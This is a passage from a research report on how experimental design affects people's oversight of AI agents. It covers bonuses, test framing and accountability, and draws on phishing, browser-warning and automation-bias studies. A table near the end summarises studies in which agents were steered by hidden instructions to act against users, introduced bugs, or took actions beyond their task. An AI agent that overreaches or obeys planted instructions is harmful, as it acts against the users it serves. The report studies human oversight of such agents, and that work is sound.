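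Some participants collected the bonus by choosing to solve a photograph and then entering the AI's answer. Such matching answers rose from 17% in the first group to 45% in the second. These figures overstate the copying, because someone who honestly solves an easy photograph will often agree with the AI. Still, participants openly said they copied for the money.

If a study of agent oversight paid participants a bonus for opening the agent's trace, the log would record many more checks. Some participants would keep the trace open only long enough to earn the bonus.

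### Pay per error in an agent's work

No experiment appears to have directly compared how often participants check an AI agent's work when one group is paid for each error they find and another receives flat pay.

Two studies of other AI output offered bonuses, but neither shows the effect of paying participants to find errors. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) examined how programmers adopt AI-written code and promised every participant an extra £1 for high-quality work. It had no flat-pay group, so it can't show whether the promise made a difference. *Confirmation bias* (2025) asked participants to judge an AI assistant's answers and told one group they could earn £6 if their checking method made another AI at least 10% more accurate when it imitated them. This bonus rewarded a method that works on new questions, so a participant could find many errors without earning it.

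Companies pay outsiders to find errors in their software. According to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), Google's programmes paid 632 security researchers from 68 countries in 2023. But these researchers set out to find bugs, and some do it full-time. Their success is weak evidence that someone using the same software to plan a weekend would notice anything wrong.

The neighbouring experiments suggest that payment in an agent study would raise checking when a careful look reliably exposes the error and the expected reward is worth the effort. The wrong museum date meets the first condition, as would a typo or a bad route through a maze. If participants already have the evidence in view and false alarms carry little penalty, payment would mainly raise flagging. A participant who sees a total $3 higher than expected can earn more just by being readier to report it. Payment is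 likely to raise neither checking nor flagging when participants are already trying hard, when the prize is remote or when they lack the knowledge to recognise the error. Participants may often lack that knowledge when the agent does specialised work.

Offering to pay participants for finding errors also implies that there are errors to find. In the earlier museum example, a $20 bonus raised the value of checking from 5 to 25 cents while the visitor's estimate of the chance of an error stayed at 2%. But she may reasonably take such a large bonus as a sign that errors are more common than that. If she raises her estimate to 50%, checking is worth $6.25, and it would still be worth $1.25 if the researchers withdrew the bonus. A comparison of bonus and flat pay can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of this information unless both groups are told, and believe, the same error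 rate.

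## Presenting the session as a test

The way a session is run, like the offer of a bonus, can hint that there are errors to find, because people usually recognise when they are being tested. Suppose a participant sits beside a researcher and thinks aloud while watching a recording of an agent booking museum tickets, then has to answer "Is this correct?" before a clock runs out. She will probably look for an error even though nobody has told her that the agent makes any.

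The table sorts these cues by the routes described earlier: information about errors, payoffs, and signals of what the researcher wants.

| Cue | Route | Likely effect on checking |
|---|---|---|
| Participants evaluate an output instead of using it | Signal: judging is the job. Payoffs: a wrong booking costs them nothing | Up or down |
| Each case ends with "Is this correct?" | Information: some answers are presumably "no". Signal: the researcher wants a considered verdict | Up |
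| A researcher watches | Signal: effort is welcome. Information: someone is there to prevent harm | Up or down |
| Participants think aloud | Signal: the researcher wants reasons. Payoffs: silence is awkward, so reading on costs little | Probably up |
| A timer runs | Payoffs: a tight limit makes checking costly. Signal: the researcher is measuring performance | Down if the limit is tight |

The question "Is this correct?" also directs the user's attention to possible errors, an effect that the rule for when checking is worthwhile leaves out. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites Clare and Levine (2019), who found that people fairly infrequently assess whether what they have just heard is true unless something prompts them to. An agent that asks "Shall I pay?" also requires a decision, but the user can answer by thinking only about whether she wants to go to the museum.

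*Think Before You Click* (2017), a thesis on phishing (fraudulent messages that appear to come from a trusted sender), describes an experiment by Yan and Gozu in which people read 36 spam emails either quickly and casually or slowly and carefully. They deleted more of the spam when they read carefully. But the experiment included no genuine emails, so careful reading may just have made people more willing to delete any email.

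### Knowing what the study is about

Parsons, McCormac and colleagues (2013), in *Phishing for the Truth*, tested how knowing the purpose of a study affects participants. They asked 117 people to play a role and manage 50 emails. Half knew that the study assessed people's ability to identify phishing, while the others knew only that they had emails to manage.

Participants who were told the study's purpose handled the phishing emails significantly better and took longer to decide. They were better at telling phishing emails from genuine ones, and a bias towards calling emails phishing did not explain the improvement. Participants with formal training in information systems did worse overall.

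Frequent errors have a different effect, mainly making people readier to flag outputs. An observer with a d′ of 1 and a threshold of 0.5 flags 69% of errors and 31% of correct outputs. If she lowers her threshold to 0.25, she flags 77% of errors and 40% of correct outputs. If her d′ instead rises to 1.5 and her threshold to 0.75, she again flags 77% of errors, but only 23% of correct outputs. Researchers often include correct outputs to detect indiscriminate flagging. This would reveal the lower threshold, but the effect found by Parsons and colleagues would look like ordinary skill.

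Their experiment doesn't isolate the wish to please, because participants who knew the study was about phishing also knew that the inbox contained phishing and what kind of problem to look for. Skitka's explanation of commission errors may have helped flight crews for a similar reason. *The design of phishing studies*, another paper with the same set-up and number of participants, treats the difference as a limit on how far results from phishing studies generalise.

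In *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, Canfield et al. (2016) gave people who knew that phishing was involved two tasks in an online scenario: deciding whether an email was phishing and deciding what to do with it. Performance depended on the task, but not on the order of the tasks or on whether people had been told how common phishing was. Asking participants in an agent study "Is this correct?" therefore measures something different from asking "What would you do next?", even if both questions are about the same run.

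### Checking on the way to something else

Outside a test, people look at an AI system's output because they want an answer, a plan or tickets. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reviews research on people in that position. It mainly concerns systems that represent an organisation, such as an airline's service chatbot, but studies of such systems are rare, so most of its evidence comes from related tasks such as AI-assisted search.

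The review provides little evidence on how often people verify answers. All 18 studies in its main table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and only two examine scepticism. The review also separates attempting to verify an answer from succeeding, which is similar to the distinction between checking and detection.

One of the six verification studies comes close to the work of an agent. Liu and colleagues (2026) had 77 people solve quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips with a chatbot. The researchers had put plausible misinformation into the chatbot's answers, and they logged each session. People who relied on the chatbot too much often copied whole paragraphs, skipped the step of understanding the task and kept going back to the chatbot. Some of them hesitated over the misinformation and then accepted it. People who relied on it less read the task carefully and worked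 through the material in smaller steps.

A study that recorded only finished trip plans would not show the hesitation. Some of those people might have answered "no" because of it if a study had asked them "Is this correct?" after each answer.

Bean and colleagues (2026), also covered by the review, show that a person with a goal can get much worse results using a language model than the model gets alone. They gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do about it. Participants who used a model identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, compared with 94.9% for the models alone, and did no better than participants who used their usual resources. The researchers didn't record whether participants checked the models' answers, so the low figure can't be attributed to a lack of checking. The patients were also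 fictional, and having nothing of their own at risk also changes how people behave.

### Other people's bank accounts

In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007), the artificial setting made people less careful. The researchers recruited 67 customers of one bank, most of them students, through flyers at Harvard that offered $25 to "help make online banking better". One group used their own accounts. A second group played a doctor doing his banking with a test account. A third group played the same doctor but was also told that he wanted to keep his password out of the wrong hands.

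Each participant sat alone and looked up harmless details, such as whether the number of pennies in the balance was odd or even. Meanwhile, software on the laptop made the connection look increasingly dangerous. It first removed signs of encryption, such as the lock icon, then replaced the picture customers had chosen to help them recognise the bank's real site with an upgrade notice. Finally, it showed a full-page browser warning that advised against continuing. The table shows how many participants entered the password anyway.

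| Sign of danger | Doctor's account | Doctor's account, security mentioned | Own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signs of encryption | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 27 of 27 |
| Chosen picture missing | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 10 of 18 (56%) | 12 of 17 (71%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |

Across all three signs, people with their own accounts behaved more securely than the two role-playing groups combined (p = 0.037). The difference from the plain role-playing group alone was not significant (p = 0.184), and a rough 95% confidence interval for that gap on the warning page is −11 to 50 percentage points. Three more people with their own accounts said they had entered their passwords after the warning, but the researchers left them out because the software had no record of it. Including them would put the own-account figure at 32% if the software was right and 44% if the participants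 were.

Personal stakes made a visible difference only when participants saw an explicit warning page. The page was hard to overlook, so people differed mainly in whether they acted on it. Nobody stopped when the lock icon was missing, including the 27 people whose own passwords seemed to be at risk. A wrong date in an agent's screenshot is more like the missing icon than the warning page, so giving participants their own tickets may do little to help them notice the error unless something on the screen draws attention to the date.

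Mentioning security in the instructions didn't help either. Role-players who read about it did slightly worse than those who didn't, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Schechter and colleagues suggest that the hint was too subtle, or that the extra paragraph made the role-playing more prominent. Their instructions described the doctor's worries, whereas the informed participants in the study by Parsons and colleagues knew what the researchers were assessing.

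In *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, Patrick (2007) argues that demand characteristics led participants in an online banking study to log in despite warnings. The study took place in a university classroom and set formal tasks that nobody could finish without a password, so refusing to log in would have felt like failing. Patrick concludes that the experiment overstates how often people ignore such warnings in real life.

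The two experiments agree if a test makes people try harder at whatever they think it is about. The informed participants thought it was about spotting phishing, while the bank customers thought it was about reporting whether the pennies were odd or even. An oversight study that tells participants to "get the tickets booked" could likewise discourage them from stopping an agent.

Patrick's account isn't the only possible one. Schechter and colleagues note that the university setting and the $25 may have made participants less careful, but that participants may also have been more careful because they guessed the study was about security or knew they were being observed. A customer at home with a bill due that day also has a stronger reason to log in than a participant doing a study task in a classroom.

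### Safe in the laboratory

Sotirakopoulos, Hawkey and Beznosov repeated an earlier laboratory study of browser warnings by Sunshine and colleagues, with a more representative sample and each participant's preferred browser. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports that in the repeat study, 80% of participants using Firefox and 72% of those using Internet Explorer continued past a warning on their bank's website. In an exit survey, 46% said they had done so because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task.

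*The Lab Study Troubles* (LERSSE, 2011), a short account by the computer security group that ran the study, reports that participants' actions differed strongly from what they said they would do in everyday life. The title of a workshop paper by the same team, *I did it because I trusted you* (Sotirakopoulos, Hawkey and Beznosov, 2010), gives the explanation in a participant's voice.

These explanations deserve some suspicion, because someone who has just ignored a security warning on a bank's website has good reason to say she would never do it at home. But participants are usually right to trust researchers. Schechter and colleagues limited their deception to making participants feel less secure than they were, and their software kept the connection to the bank encrypted while showing fake danger signs. A participant in an agent study can similarly assume that the researchers won't let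 the agent charge her card for the wrong tickets, so she may think an error is likely and still expect to lose nothing from it.

### Whether a laboratory rate is an upper bound

Researchers often assume that if people miss errors in a laboratory, where they are alert, they will miss at least as many at home. Akhawe and Felt recount that Dhamija and colleagues reasoned this way in 2006, after asking 22 people to tell phishing sites from real ones. Fifteen participants (68%) quickly clicked past a browser warning without reading it. Because the participants knew to look for signs of danger, Dhamija and colleagues considered 68% a lower bound on how often people ignore the warning.

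The assumption is easier to examine if the share of errors that people stop is broken into parts:

share stopped = r × d × s

Here r is the share of people who check, d is, as before, the chance that checking exposes the error, and s is the share of those detecting an error who act on it. Presenting the session as a test usually raises r. But the laboratory figure is an upper bound only if the whole product is at least as large in the laboratory as at home, and d and s can both be larger at home.

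Low stakes can reduce both r and s. Whalen and Inkpen, whose study Schechter and colleagues describe, had people shop and log in with invented card details and asked them to treat the data as their own. Until the researchers told them to behave securely, many didn't check whether a page was secure because "it was not their own data". Similarly, a participant reviewing a stranger's $500 flight may not bother to check the agent's work, because she has little to gain except the researchers' approval, while a user with her own money at stake has good reason to check even when errors are rare.

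Missing context lowers d, the chance that a check exposes the error. Say the museum visitor asked her agent for "weekend tickets" after arranging to meet her sister on Saturday, and the agent booked Sunday. She will recognise the mistake, but a participant who has only the written request will see nothing wrong. If 90% of participants check and 20% of those checks expose the error, they detect 18% of such errors. If only 30% of users check at home but 80% of their checks expose the error, they detect 24%.

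Many phishing studies have this problem. Wu and colleagues, whose study Schechter and colleagues also describe, asked people to handle email for a fictional John Smith and protect his passwords. The attacks fooled them 34% of the time, although they had been trained to use a security toolbar. Someone who has just started handling Smith's email can't know which shops he uses, so they can't tell, as he could, whether to expect a message from one.

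Context can also make people easier to fool. When Jagatic and colleagues sent university students phishing emails without their prior consent, 72% responded to a message that seemed to come from a friend, compared with 16% when the sender was unknown. Participants in a role-playing study handle a stranger's inbox, which has no messages from their own friends, so the study would miss this weakness and overstate how well people protect themselves.

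Trust in the researcher acts mainly on s. When every participant sees a full-page warning and most continue, their failure to stop is weak evidence of how well they can detect danger. This problem affects studies in which participants carry out a task much more than studies that ask them for a verdict. Answering "no" to "Is this correct?" is easy and interrupts nothing, so s should be close to 1 however safe the participant feels.

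Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings that appeared in Firefox and Chrome during normal browsing in 2013. Firefox users continued past 33% of warnings about a site's security certificate. In laboratory studies of earlier versions of much the same warning, Sunshine and colleagues had recorded 55% on a bank's website, and Sotirakopoulos and colleagues 80%. People heeded the warnings more often in ordinary use than in the laboratory, so the laboratory results were not an upper bound on how often people heed them.

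Akhawe and Felt attribute only some of the gap to the laboratory setting. Part of it may also come from Mozilla's changes to the wording of the warning after the laboratory studies, and from the sample, since the 33% was measured among people who used pre-release versions of Firefox and had agreed to share data.

Chrome users continued past 70% of comparable warnings, which is within the range of the laboratory results for Firefox. But repeat visits affected the two browsers' rates differently, because Firefox could save a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, someone who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

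All these warnings pointed out the danger, so the comparison can't show whether laboratory studies also understate how often people find errors without a warning. For those errors, the upper bound is most believable when participants know to look for errors, have time to look and can see everything the user would need to recognise one. The $20 study described at the start of the report meets these conditions if the written request says "Saturday" and the screenshot says "Sunday". If only the user knows about the meeting with her sister, participants could read all forty screenshots and still catch fewer errors than she would by glancing at the basket.

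## Holding participants accountable for the result

If the agent mistakenly books the museum for Sunday, the visitor will have to explain the mistake to her sister, but a laboratory participant who approves the same booking answers to nobody unless the researchers arrange it. Some researchers have done so, for example by telling participants that they will be interviewed, to see whether people who expect questions make fewer mistakes.

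A user who reads the message "You are responsible for this booking" has a duty, but she hasn't been told that anyone will ask her about it. If she knows she has to go over the booking with her manager on Friday, she is accountable, because she expects to have to justify what she did. She might feel responsible without the message or the meeting. In a master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) similarly defines responsibility as an obligation and accountability as a readiness to explain oneself to others.

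Participants who are held accountable don't necessarily feel responsible or check more. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, participants who read that they were responsible and would later face questions felt more responsible, but didn't detectably check more.

### When having to explain oneself helps

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces biases, leaves them unchanged or makes them worse. Accountability improves thinking most reliably when people learn about it before they decide, don't know the audience's views, and expect the audience to care how they reached their decision. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock added that people also have to respect the audience, and that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment.

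People who don't know an audience's views can't simply say what it wants to hear, so they often look for weaknesses in their own reasoning before anyone else can. Tetlock and Kim (1987) call this "preemptive self-criticism". People who do know the audience's views can more easily agree with it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested a model built on these three responses in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. A user who learns about Friday's meeting after paying may therefore spend her time justifying the choice of Sunday.

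Accountability can also make people more responsive to a researcher's hints. In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance*, 247 students watched videos of four fictional employees and rated their performance. The researchers had set each employee's true score by varying the proportion of good and bad performance shown. Students who had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing rated more accurately than the others. But when the researchers told students that earlier ratings had been too low, the accountable students gave more favourable ratings than the others. A hint that an agent is unreliable might similarly have more effect on participants who expect to explain their verdicts.

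The audience's interest in the process matters for a reason that the earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile makes clear. Let A be what it is worth to the participant to avoid admitting that she missed an error, and J what it is worth to be able to describe a proper check when someone asks how she decided. She checks when

p × d × (L + B + A) + J > c

Like L and B, A counts only if checking exposes an error. J counts whether or not anything was wrong. For a stranger's tickets with no bonus, where checking takes 20 cents' worth of effort and exposes an error half the time, A or J would have to exceed these values to make her check without the other:

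| Chance of an error | A, for questions about the result | J, for questions about the process |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.80 | $0.20 |
| 10% | $4 | $0.20 |
| 2% | $20 | $0.20 |
| 0.1% | $400 | $0.20 |

Like pay for accuracy, accountability for results gives participants little reason to check a reliable agent. Asking them how they worked can make them check no matter how rare errors are, but they may check only as much as they need to give a respectable answer.

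### Students and pilots

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how accountability affected students doing the simulated flight task described earlier. Making students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. According to Wilkins, both omission and commission errors fell.

The fall in omission errors is the more surprising result, because nothing in Skitka's experiment with crews had significantly reduced them, not even a second crew member. Accountability for overall performance may have worked because it applies all the time, so a student who expects to explain her performance has a reason to watch the gauges even when the aid gives no alert.

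The effect of accountability presumably depends on what people have to account for. A missed event lowers both overall performance and accuracy, so students accountable for either had good reason to look for errors. Staff who have to justify slow bookings would instead have a reason to approve the agent's choice without checking it.

Students who are held accountable for accuracy also learn what the researchers care about. Wilkins notes that in earlier accountability research the researcher was present and posed as an authority figure. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from participants wanting to satisfy that person.

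The finding still appears in practical advice. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) states that accountability for performance or accuracy reduced automation bias, whereas greater proficiency with AI doesn't reliably do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes only the weaker claim that the bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

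The result with professional pilots was different. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated scenarios in which the automation could lead them into omission and commission errors. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. When the researchers then compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt, those who felt more accountable had double-checked the automation more.

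That second result is a correlation, and the researchers found it only after the planned comparison had shown no effect. They controlled which accountability condition each pilot was in, but not how accountable the pilot felt. Careful pilots may both feel accountable and double-check, without the feeling causing the checking.

Suppose that half of all pilots are careful by temperament. Careful pilots double-check 80% of the time, and 80% of them say they feel accountable. The others double-check 30% of the time, and 20% of them say they feel accountable. Pilots who say they feel accountable will then double-check 70% of the time and the rest 40%, even if making pilots feel more accountable would not change how often they double-check. Double-checking could also lead pilots to say they feel accountable, since a pilot who double-checks has good reason to describe herself that way.

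Searching for patterns afterwards also increases the risk of a chance finding. If researchers compare pilots on ten questionnaire answers that are unrelated to each other and to checking, there is about a 40% chance that at least one comparison will reach the usual 5% significance level.

Burdick, Skitka and colleagues had already reported in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996) that people who saw themselves as accountable showed less automation bias. The same objections apply to that comparison.

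But the pilots' results don't show that accountability is useless either. Airline pilots already answer to their employer and to regulators, so one more person asking questions in a simulator may have added little. Students had no such obligations, so being held accountable could change their behavior more.

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, tested whether accountability helps more when automation is less reliable. They had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but accountability eliminated this difference. They conclude that accountability may offset the harm from an unreliable aid.

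With about 13 students in each combination of aid and accountability, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between two such groups extends 0.8 standard deviations either way. The experiment could therefore have missed a sizeable difference between the accountable groups. Even the better aid was wrong one time in five, and accountability for results has more effect when errors are that common, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that fail on 2% of tasks.

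### Sharing the job with a robot

A user who reviews an agent's work shares the job with it, and people often put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone. Psychologists call this social loafing. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, looked for it among 42 students who inspected 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Some students inspected the boards alone. Others received boards that a robot arm called Panda had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects it had found. (The robot only pretended to inspect anything.)

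The images were blurred except for a small square that the students moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of each board they examined and for how long. The robot correctly marked all 72 defects in the first three blocks of images. In the fourth block it marked 19 and missed five. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, compared with 3.3 for students working after the robot.

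Yet the two groups spent about the same time on each board and each uncovered around 90% of it. Both said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students working after the robot looked at the boards less attentively, like the spacecraft operators who called up the right readings without taking them in. An oversight study that measured whether participants opened the trace, or asked how responsible they felt, would probably have missed the difference too.

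It is less certain that sharing responsibility caused the difference. Students in the robot group had just seen 72 correct marks in a row, so they may have stopped looking carefully simply because they expected few misses. The researchers also advertised the two conditions as separate studies, one on "human–robot collaboration" and the other on "visual inspection", which may have attracted different students. The statistical evidence is moderate. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to be one-sided, because the test statistic of −1.83 corresponds to a two-sided value of about 0.07.

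Cymek and colleagues think loafing may be greater outside the laboratory, where people don't assume someone is analysing their behaviour. They tried to make their participants feel less observed by seating them out of the experimenter's sight and recording mouse movements instead of eye movements. Most studies in which a researcher watches someone review an agent's work make participants feel more observed.

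### Explaining oneself when an AI is involved

Wilkins ran one of the few experiments on accountability in which a computer agent acts alongside the person. Forty students each ran a simulated hospital while the agent ran another, and each side could lend the other doctors, nurses and surgeons. Half the students read on a training slide that a subject-matter expert would interview them afterwards "to justify your strategies". The rest were told that a hard-drive fault meant no data would be recorded, and an unplugged drive lay beside the computer to make this believable.

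Students who expected the interview lent the agent an average of 13.9 members of staff, compared with 9.3 in the other group. As a result, the agent's hospital treated more patients (58.0 against 53.2), while the students' own hospitals treated fewer (79.6 against 82.6). The combined totals, 137.6 and 135.8, were too close to tell apart. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which describes a closely matching experiment with 40 people, also reports that accountable participants took more time.

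One line on a training slide can therefore change how people work with an agent, although lending the agent a nurse is different from checking its work. Because the control group believed nothing was being recorded, the comparison combines the effects of the interview and of being recorded. Participants in most studies know researchers are collecting data, so even without an interview they would probably behave somewhere between these two groups.

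A questionnaire did not detect the interview's effect. When Wilkins asked students how prepared they were to justify their decisions, those who expected an interview averaged 5.6 out of 7 and the others averaged 6.0, a difference small enough to be chance. The question may not measure accountability, since someone worried about an interview can feel badly prepared for it.

A much larger experiment shows how accountability can make results worse. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to categorise images. The freelancers answered, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. An HR specialist would review their results and help choose the 30% who would be invited back at double the pay. The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy and, for some workers, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer,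 which those workers knew.

Workers whose switching was visible changed to the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the rest. Their accuracy was also lower, at 76.4% against 79.1%. They spent about two seconds longer on their initial answers but were no more accurate on them, and became no better at judging when to accept the AI's recommendation.

These workers knew about the review in advance, and it covered part of how they worked as well as their results. That sounds like the kind of accountability that Lerner and Tetlock found helpful, except that the workers thought they knew the audience's views. They feared that switching to the AI's answer often would look like a lack of confidence in their own judgment, even though they had been told that the specialist was instructed to consider only expected accuracy. Their fear had some basis, because when Almog later paid returning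 workers to assess others, they penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer. The specialist also saw only the number of switches and never heard the reasons for them.

People who review an agent's work may have the same worry. If they think approving everything looks lazy, they can reject a few bookings to look careful. They would flag more bookings without getting better at detecting errors, and in an oversight study that included only wrong bookings, this would look like success.

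### Interviews that nobody meant as a manipulation

Many user studies end with an interview, and researchers often mention it in the consent form so that participants know how long the session will take. A sentence such as "We will finish with a 15-minute conversation about how you used the agent" meets all the conditions under which accountability improves thinking. Participants learn about the conversation before they start, probably respect the researcher, don't know the researcher's views, and know that the questions will be about how they worked. The researchers may regard the interview as a way to collect comments, but it also gives participants a reason to have something sensible to say about the trace.

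Other routine features can have a similar effect. An invitation from a named researcher gives participants someone to disappoint, especially if she also teaches them. A text box with the question "Why did you approve this?" after the first booking makes them expect the same question after the second. Screen recording prevents them from later claiming to have read a trace they never opened.

If everyone in a study expects the interview, the recorded checking rate will probably be too high. Announcing the interview only after the task would remove this effect, but participants would then tend to defend what they had already done. Their explanations would therefore be less reliable evidence of why they did or didn't check.

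### Accountability in ordinary work

People are not necessarily more accountable in a laboratory than at work. Researchers usually promise participants anonymity, and participants hear no more about the result after the session. An employee who approves an agent's travel bookings leaves a record with her name on it. Her manager, whom she will continue to work for, will want to know what happened if he arrives at the airport on the wrong day.

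The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four others. Five of the nine had Mechanical Turk workers do tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no evidence of the bias had experts do tasks that matched their work, and three more studies of that kind found only weak evidence of it. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive to review the AI's recommendations caused much of the bias in earlier studies. But the experts also knew more about their tasks, so they may have recognised more errors without trying any harder.

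Ordinary accountability is also more complicated than an interview with one researcher. Bagley (2007) points out that experiments on auditors usually make them accountable to one superior, whereas in practice they answer to several parties. Bagley's experiment found that auditors were more apprehensive about being evaluated the more parties they answered to, but found no effect of this apprehension on their performance.

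However, more accountability at work doesn't guarantee more checking. Managers tend to ask questions after something has gone wrong, and employees often know what their managers want to hear. If a manager mainly wants bookings done quickly, an employee can satisfy him by approving the agent's choices. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* describes research in which AI systems designed for immediate efficiency were associated with growing reliance over time. When those systems later gave incorrect guidance, people were less able to detect even obvious errors.

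People who use an agent for their own purposes vary just as much in whether they expect to answer to someone for the result. A woman who has an agent book museum tickets for a Saturday she promised her sister expects to have to explain a wrong date to her. If she were going alone, she would still lose the price of the tickets, but nobody would ask why she hadn't opened the agent's trace.

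## What participants were told in experiments with AI agents

An experiment with an AI agent usually combines several of these influences. In a single session, researchers may ask whether the agent's work is correct, plant errors in most of the tasks and sit beside the participant.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three small studies of a web agent. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did office tasks with agents made to act against them by hidden instructions. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked with a coding agent that introduced bugs. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people approved or denied an agent's actions during a simulated day. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 22 people supervised an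 agent on websites with dark patterns, designs that manipulate users into choices they might not otherwise make.

| Study | Instruction | Error notice | Error rate | Pay | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, first study | Complete three tasks with the agent | None described | Not fixed | Not stated | Whether the finished task was right | Wrong in 1 of 9, 5 of 10 and 10 of 12 attempts |
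| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | Decide whether finished outputs are correct | None described | Two-thirds of outputs | Not stated | Wrong outputs caught | 39%, 52% and 65%, by interface |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | The same, with a five-minute timer | None described | Half of outputs | Not stated | Wrong outputs caught | 54% with either interface |
| Li and colleagues | Do a job with the agent, such as choosing a candidate | One of three warnings, at random | An attack in every task | €9 an hour | "Anything unusual" reported afterwards | 8.6%, 20.0% and 25.0%, by warning |
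| Dissanayake and colleagues | Build a program feature with the agent | Passing the checks doesn't guarantee correct code | Two-thirds of tasks, half of them with a visible failure | Paid for their time | Hidden bugs fixed | 28% in round one, 51% in round two |
| Yan | Supervise an agent's actions | None described | 7 of 18 actions went beyond the task | $10 | Unrequested actions approved when the agent asked | 40%, 46% and 67%, by permission system |
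| Tang and colleagues | Watch the agent and let it continue or skip the task | None, and the study's focus was undisclosed | A dark pattern on every website | $25 an hour | Manipulation avoided | Better than working alone for 10 of 16 patterns |

None of the experiments in the table randomly assigned some participants to be told to look for errors and others to use the agent as they liked. Li and colleagues came closest, by randomising warnings. Estimating the effect of the instruction therefore requires comparing studies that also differ in many other ways.

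### Using an agent and judging its output

The first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues most resembled ordinary use. Twelve employees of a large technology company tried Magentic-UI, a web agent from Microsoft Research. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, listing the tuna appetisers on a recipe website, and working out how much a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes. The researchers encouraged participants to think aloud but do not report asking them to look for errors.

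Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. The most common cause, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer. The ten wrong answers therefore include some from people who detected a problem but couldn't solve it, so they don't measure how often participants missed errors.

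The results also depend on what counts as an error. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues treated the agent's default choices as correct unless a participant had asked for something else. For example, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

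In the other two studies, participants imagined that finished tasks were their own and decided whether the results were correct. The table shows error detection by interface, with counts calculated from the published percentages and confidence scores.

| Study | Interface | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Flowchart of the agent's steps | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 |
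| Second | Summary with links to evidence | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 |
| Second | List of requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 |
| Third | Ordinary trace | 13 of 24 (54%) | 22 of 24 |
| Third | Trace linked to requirements and assumptions | 13 of 24 (54%) | 24 of 24 |

The flowchart may have scored low because its errors were harder to find, since each interface in the second study had its own set of tasks. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted the answer "Insufficient information to confirm". The third study balanced the tasks across interfaces. People caught no more errors with the new design than with the ordinary trace, but the new design made them more confident when they missed one (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

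Participants flagged surprisingly few outputs as wrong, given that their task was to judge correctness. In the second study, answering "No" every time would have been right about two-thirds of the time, more often than participants were with the flowchart (57%) or the linked summary (63%). The threshold formula from the discussion of error rates gives a rough estimate of the error rate participants expected. If they weighed both kinds of mistake equally, their answers fit an ideal observer who expects about 28% of outputs to be wrong in the second study and 18% in the third. The actual error rates were 67% and 50%.

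The samples are too small to take those estimates literally, but they suggest that participants hadn't adjusted to the planted error rate. The procedure as described gave participants no feedback on their verdicts, whereas people in the luggage experiments learned from feedback how common weapons were. In a short study without feedback, frequent errors may therefore distort flagging less than the formula implies.

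The participants' level of effort is harder to carry over to ordinary use. In the third study, they could use the browser freely, and many redid the whole task themselves. Several said they wanted a lighter way to check because they would not put in that much effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. One said they "can shut [their] brain off" when using these systems. If 30% of users checked as thoroughly at home as these participants did, and the rest didn't check at all, users would catch about 16% of such errors instead of 54%.

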